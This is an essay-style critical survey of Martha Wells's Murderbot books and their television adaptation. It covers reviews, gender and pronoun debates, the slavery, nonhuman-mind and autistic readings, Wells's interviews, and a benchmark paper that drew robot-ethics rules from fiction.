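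Amritesh, writing in *Strange Horizons*, found both losses and gains in the television adaptation. Ten episodes turn a quick novella into "more of a wandering marathon", and the satire of corporate life loses its subtlety because the show spells out what the book left readers to work out. In exchange, the survey team become full characters, and the soap opera *Sanctuary Moon* matters more. When Mensah has a panic attack, which Murderbot has no training to handle, it calms her by playing an episode with a breathing exercise.

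Amritesh's best example of the change is the scene in which malware is taking over Murderbot and it asks the humans to kill it. In the book, the reader experiences this from inside Murderbot's failing mind, and Murderbot shoots itself when the others hesitate. On screen, the crew refuse aloud, one after another, and then have to watch. Amritesh concluded that the book makes the reader feel like Murderbot, while the show lets the viewer see what it is like to be near it. Munro, who found the humans essential to the books, thought the adaptation got this right.

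Another objection was that Murderbot has no gender, while Skarsgård is a man and looks like one. Alex Brown (2025), in *The Martha Wells Book Club*, an essay for Reactor, was already frustrated with readers who call Murderbot "he" because it wears armour, or "she" because it is protective. Brown, who is genderqueer, admitted in the comments to "complicated feelings" about Skarsgård but thought Murderbot still came across as genderless. Brown's reasons were that Skarsgård doesn't play Murderbot as a man, that the crew mostly don't treat it as one, and that viewers have to accept that a genderless person needn't look androgynous. Another commenter liked Skarsgård in the part but still tells people to read *All Systems Red* first.

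Some reviewers used the wrong pronouns for Murderbot, and not always because of the show. Theory-Practice's reviewer, who had not watched it, calls Murderbot "he" throughout, and Metaphorosis's review of *System Collapse* refers to "her crew".

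## Interpretations of Murderbot: captive worker, nonhuman mind, autistic person

Critics have disagreed since the first book about what Murderbot is, and reviewers who call it "he" or "her" have already taken a position. Some see a slave, others see a machine mind with no wish to be human, and many autistic, transgender and nonbinary readers recognize their own lives. Most people hold more than one of these views. In 2019 Sheehan named trans people, immigrants and autistic people among those whose experience Murderbot mirrors, and thought all of those readings were right. The readings conflict in places, though, because they give different accounts of what Murderbot escaped when it disabled its governor module.

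### Company property

Wells has been firmest about the slavery interpretation. In a 2024 speech quoted in Freethought Blogs' *You’ve all read the Murderbot series, I presume?* (2024), she said it was weird that many people took *All Systems Red* for "a cute robot story", since she thought she was writing about slavery, personhood and bodily autonomy. She also quoted Ann Leckie's argument that the usual "AI takes over" plot is really a slave revolt with the slaves cast as all-powerful villains. In Meghan Herbst's profile for *Wired*, *Murderbot, She Wrote* (2024), a woman at a library reading in Texas asks whether the social and political side of the stories was intentional, and Wells says it was.

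In *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023, first published in 2020), K. Eason writes that SecUnits are a good investment because they aim better than human guards and don't shoot unnecessarily. They are also disposable. Companies control their human workers through indentures, which can last for generations, but they control SecUnits by force, using a governor module whose punishment Murderbot compares to "being shot by a high-grade energy weapon, only from the inside out".

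Eason compares Wells's work with Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner*, in which a corporation manufactures artificial people, called replicants, as slave labour. Investigators identify replicants by testing their empathy. The film undermines this test by showing replicants who love and grieve, while the corporation's humans do their jobs mechanically. But the replicants' only real choice is a doomed rebellion, and Eason thinks Wells goes further by imagining other ways to live.

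Preservation is only a partial answer because, although its people treat Murderbot as a person, its law requires every construct to have a human guardian. Eason finds a better model in ART, which offers to alter Murderbot's body and leaves the choice to Murderbot. In *Network Effect*, Murderbot similarly sends Three the code for disabling a governor module and asks for help, with no guarantee that Three will use the code or help anybody.

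This explains the end of *All Systems Red* well, where Murderbot leaves a kind owner as well as a cruel one. Eason makes ART a little too gentle, though. When they first meet in *Artificial Condition*, the ship scares Murderbot by showing how easily it could destroy Murderbot's mind.

Amritesh, in *Strange Horizons*, calls the module proof that a being can be sentient and still be property. The company knows that SecUnits feel pain, since it uses pain to control them. Amritesh concludes that personhood is recognition "from those who benefit most from denying it". That can't be quite right, because Murderbot would then not have been a person while it was hiding. Amritesh also describes Murderbot as conscious and capable of suffering throughout, so the company is better described as withholding legal standing.

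The slavery interpretation is weakest at explaining how Murderbot uses its freedom. Murderbot spends about four years doing the same job and watching serials, and it never takes much interest in freeing other constructs on principle. Wells partly explained this in Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Martha Wells* (2020), saying that Murderbot had to overcome its own inertia and the fears left by "a lifetime of abuse" more than any programming. She told Liptak that the company had distorted security into something like the work of a prison guard. Over the novellas, Murderbot works out which parts of the job it likes, mainly keeping people safe while they do what they want.

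### A person with no wish to be human

Wells also wanted to imagine what an AI would want, rather than what humans think it would want, as she said in KBIA's 2021 radio interview *'Murderbot' Is Not Your Typical AI* and in an essay for *New Scientist*. She conceded in the essay that there is no real way to know. She was tired of stories in which the AI longs to become human. She told Liptak that her own AI would not want that and would not particularly like humans, though it would like the entertainment they make.

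The clearest support in the books for reading Murderbot as a nonhuman mind is a conversation in *Exit Strategy*. Murderbot tells Mensah that it doesn't want to be human. She replies that many humans will find this hard to understand, because they assume that anything that looks human must want to become human. Murderbot calls that assumption the dumbest thing it has ever heard.

Murderbot prefers other programmed beings or its favourite serials to human company. Its story is about finding out what it wants to do as a free agent, not about becoming more like its human friends. Robin Anne Reid argues in a scholarly chapter on the series that this attitude to humans subverts the conventions of space opera.

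Wells also pointed Liptak to *Artificial Condition*, where she thought it important for ART to offer Murderbot a more human appearance and for Murderbot to say no. In the novella, Murderbot does accept some alterations, but it refuses a more drastic plan that includes sexual parts. Wells explained in *Ask the Author* that it had none to begin with because it didn't seem logical to give a SecUnit any human parts that weren't directly useful for security.

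After the surgery, Murderbot realizes it had been reluctant because looking more human will make it harder to pretend that it isn't a person. It can't yet separate being a person from being human, as it later can in *Exit Strategy*.

Reviewers have often praised Murderbot for its humanity, a quality it denies having. Publishers Weekly's review of the first book refers to Murderbot's "rigorously denied humanity", and Sheehan marvelled that "something so alien can be so human". Petra Mayer of NPR Books told KBIA that Murderbot is "a lot more human than a lot of humans I know".

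These reviewers mostly use "human" as a compliment, meaning vulnerable, funny or easy to sympathize with. Murderbot could be all of those without wanting to become human, so the praise doesn't refute Wells. But it does rest on the assumption Mensah describes, that being human is the best thing anyone can be.

Murderbot has human neural tissue, and in a 2025 Scientific American interview, *We’re Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, Wells said that this tissue is why it suffers from anxiety and depression. ART has no such tissue and doesn't suffer from them. On this account, the traits that readers most often identify with come from Murderbot's human part, so Murderbot is a poor example of what a machine would want.

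But in the same answer, Wells also explained the difference by saying that ART's makers intended it to work as part of a team and that it has never had to deal with most of what Murderbot has been through. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether the difference comes from tissue, treatment or both. Murderbot itself says in *All Systems Red* that it is wrong to think of a construct as half bot and half human, because that makes the halves sound discrete. It describes itself as "one whole confused entity".

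ART is a better test of whether Wells can write a nonhuman mind. It has no human body or tissue, but it is sarcastic, worries about its crew and gets absorbed in Murderbot's serials. Either such feelings don't depend on biology in these books, or Wells has made her machines more like people than she intended.

### An autistic or gender-nonconforming person

Murderbot dislikes being touched, avoids eye contact and would rather watch people's faces through a security camera. It finds ordinary social behaviour confusing and knows an enormous amount about its favourite shows. A review of the television series in SFRA Review (2026) lists several of these traits as signs of an autistic-coded character and notes that many neurodivergent fans of the books had already noticed them.

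In *I Don’t Want to Be Human*, Rachel S. Anderson (2024) studies those readers' response and compares the governor module with masking, in which autistic people hide their natural behaviour to pass as non-autistic. A SecUnit must behave as its owners expect or be hurt, much as an autistic person may learn to imitate others to avoid being punished or shut out.

The comparison works even better after Murderbot disables the module. The module no longer enforces the act, but Murderbot still has to stand motionless, keep its face blank and show no initiative, because exposure would be dangerous. The working module, which causes pain the wearer can't control, is closer to behavioural conditioning. In *Embracing the robotic*, a study of fan fiction about robots, Teddy Hogerhuis (2026) recounts how the psychologist Ivar Lovaas developed a therapy to suppress autistic behaviour, and reports criticism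 that such therapies treat a person like a programmable machine.

Some autistic people object to robot characters because of a long tradition, which Hogerhuis traces, of describing autistic people as cold, empty or mechanical. A robot with recognizably autistic traits may reinforce the belief that autistic people lack feeling, and people who believe that may find it easier to mistreat them.

Autistic readers who defend the books reply that Murderbot has plenty of feelings and that its narration is full of them, even though it would rather not discuss them. They also point out that Murderbot doesn't have to turn out to be like everyone else to earn respect. Many well-meaning robot stories do end that way, which offers little comfort to people who really are different. The books even treat simple ship pilots that communicate only in code as people, which some autistic readers find meaningful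 because many autistic people speak little or not at all. According to Hogerhuis, Anderson found that autistic fans distinguish Murderbot from robot characters who uphold the machine stereotype.

This is a good answer to the charge that Murderbot is an insult, but it is weaker as a claim about changing minds. Flicks' *A newly liberated psyche comes to understand itself in warm, funny Murderbot* argues that autistic-coded robots probably do little for non-autistic audiences, who rarely notice the coding, but can comfort autistic people who want to see a little of their own world. *Murderbot Gets Us In Ways Humans Don’t* quotes Anderson, who makes a similar case for the books because they represent neurodivergent readers from the inside instead of through a neurotypical observer.

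Readers have made a similar argument about gender. Reid, who writes as a queer autistic person, treats human expectations about gender as one more set of social demands that Murderbot struggles with. Anya Johanna DeNiro (2023) reads *All Systems Red* as a trans woman in *Life Lessons From a Murderbot*, an essay first published in 2018. She compares disabling the module to coming out to oneself as trans, after which one has to find the gap between what one wants and what one is supposed to want.

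DeNiro sees most of the survey team as good allies, who accept Murderbot without making the story about themselves and defend it when Gurathin is hostile. But living with them would still mean pretending to be an augmented human and making conversation. For DeNiro, Murderbot's departure shows one of the hardest truths in the book, that even the best allies may not be enough. The slavery interpretation attributes the departure to Mensah's purchase of Murderbot's contract, while DeNiro's explains why Murderbot might have left even if she hadn't bought it.

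### What Wells has said about autism

Wells told the Science Fiction Book Club in September 2020 that she hadn't intended Murderbot to have autism spectrum traits, but that she was drawing on her own experience, including her anger, frustration and social anxiety. In February 2024 she told Locus that Murderbot's interior voice was very similar to her own and that she had finally used the character to talk about her anxiety and depression.

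Anderson, writing the same year, says Wells first resisted her readers' diagnosis and later acknowledged a neurodivergent identity. By May 2025 Wells spoke about it more directly, as in the interview announced by The Cultural Gutter's *I didn’t know how non-neurotypical I was until Murderbot* (2025). Later that year, she told Scientific American that she hadn't known she "probably had autism" until she wrote the story and people began to talk to her about it. When readers asked how she had portrayed neurodiversity so well, her reaction was "That's just how my brain works."

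The later statements don't really contradict the first. In 2020 Wells denied that she had intended the traits, and in 2025 she explained how they could have got into the book unintentionally. She said "probably", so she was not announcing a diagnosis.

How much this matters depends on what a critic means by "autistic-coded". Hogerhuis, following the fan studies scholar Christa Mullis, uses the term for traits so obvious that audiences conclude the character must be autistic, whatever the author intended. On that definition, neither Wells's denial in 2020 nor her self-description in 2025 settles whether Murderbot is autistic-coded. The same standard ought to apply to readings of the books as being about slavery. Her speech is strong evidence of her intent, but the owned guards and indentured workers are in the books regardless of it.

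### Whose device is the governor module?

The governor module failed to protect anyone from the massacre in Murderbot's past, which malware caused. SecUnits' owners would call the module a safety device because the units are strong and armed, but Murderbot saves lives in every book without a working one.

This is a limited argument about controlling dangerous machines, because Wells decided that her free SecUnit would be decent. Gurathin's view is more careful than his friends acknowledge. He tells them that he does think of Murderbot as a person, "An angry, heavily armed person who has no reason to trust us." Accepting that a being is a person doesn't settle whether it is safe, and Gurathin is entitled to worry about both.

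The interpretations can be tested against each other using a scene from *All Systems Red*, much of which DeNiro quotes. The team already know that Murderbot is free. Gurathin presses it about its dislike of being looked at. Its jaw tightens enough to trigger a performance alert, and it replies, "You don't need to look at me. I'm not a sexbot." Ratthi says that it's shy. Overse says that it doesn't want to interact with humans and asks why it should, considering how they treat constructs. Gurathin then remarks that although Murderbot has no governor module, they could still punish it by looking at it.

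Overse states the slavery interpretation almost word for word. Murderbot's reply supports her, since companies rent out other constructs for sex and their bodies are meant to be looked at. But Murderbot remains uncomfortable in later books, even among friends who have no power over it, and having been owned only partly explains this.

Autistic readers offer a simpler explanation, that eye contact and close attention can be distressing even when nobody means any harm. Gurathin's remark supports this, because in it a human stare takes the place of the module. In the television version, he goes further and orders Murderbot to hold eye contact. In the book, though, Murderbot objects chiefly to other people looking at *it*. It has spent years behind an opaque faceplate, is out of practice at controlling its expression, and until recently could have been destroyed if its face had given it away.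 An autistic person may well know that fear, but Murderbot's has a specific cause in the plot.

Reading Murderbot as a nonhuman mind explains the least here. It explains why Murderbot, which can see a whole room through its cameras, doesn't need to face anyone, and why it experiences a clenched jaw as a fault report, but not why being seen hurts. Ratthi's word "shy", which is used of people and animals, does explain that.

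### What the books suggest about real AI

Some readers have taken the series as a guide to real machines. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, interviewed Wells for its podcast. It presented the books as a powerful tool for thinking about robotics and AI on the battlefield, including how soldiers will relate to machines that take over more of their work.

Wells did little research on real AI for the books. In 2025 she told *Scientific American* that Murderbot is a machine intelligence and ChatGPT is not. She described large language models as pattern-matching systems that companies call artificial intelligence for marketing, and she thought a sentient machine was probably "years and years and years away". In her *New Scientist* essay, she wrote that the "predictive text bots" of the time were no more sentient than a coffee cup and less useful.

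These were her opinions of the systems she knew then. Usefulness is separate from sentience and changes much faster, so the joke about the coffee cup is now more dated than her doubt about whether the systems are sentient.

Wells also suspected that characters like hers had made the marketing easier. Generations of likeable fictional machines may have persuaded people that machine intelligence is possible and already here, and people readily treat laptops and phones as if alive. This complicates using Murderbot to argue for the rights of present-day chatbots. Wells had human captives in mind when the interviewer asked about the Corporation Rim. She talked about companies that count as persons and about billionaires taking indentured servants to Mars.

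AI researchers have also used the series, but only indirectly. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) presents a test of robot ethics built from 824 works of fiction, film and popular science, including *Network Effect*, *Fugitive Telemetry* and, as a separate entry, the whole Murderbot series. The researchers prompted a language model to name works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical decision, recall those moments, and write questions with good and bad answers. The model then derived rules of conduct from the answers, and the researchers assembled these rules into "constitutions" for robots.

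The researchers never processed the text of the books. They acknowledge that the model may have recalled some scenes incorrectly, as when its account of *The Terminator* included an invented, nobler motive for the machine's nuclear attack. They argue that such errors don't matter for their purpose, because an invented dilemma can be just as hard as a real one, but the errors do matter to anyone who wants to know what Wells wrote. The paper reports that the machines of science fiction made choices that people approved of only 21.2% of the time, but that figure covers many works, with no separate result for Murderbot.
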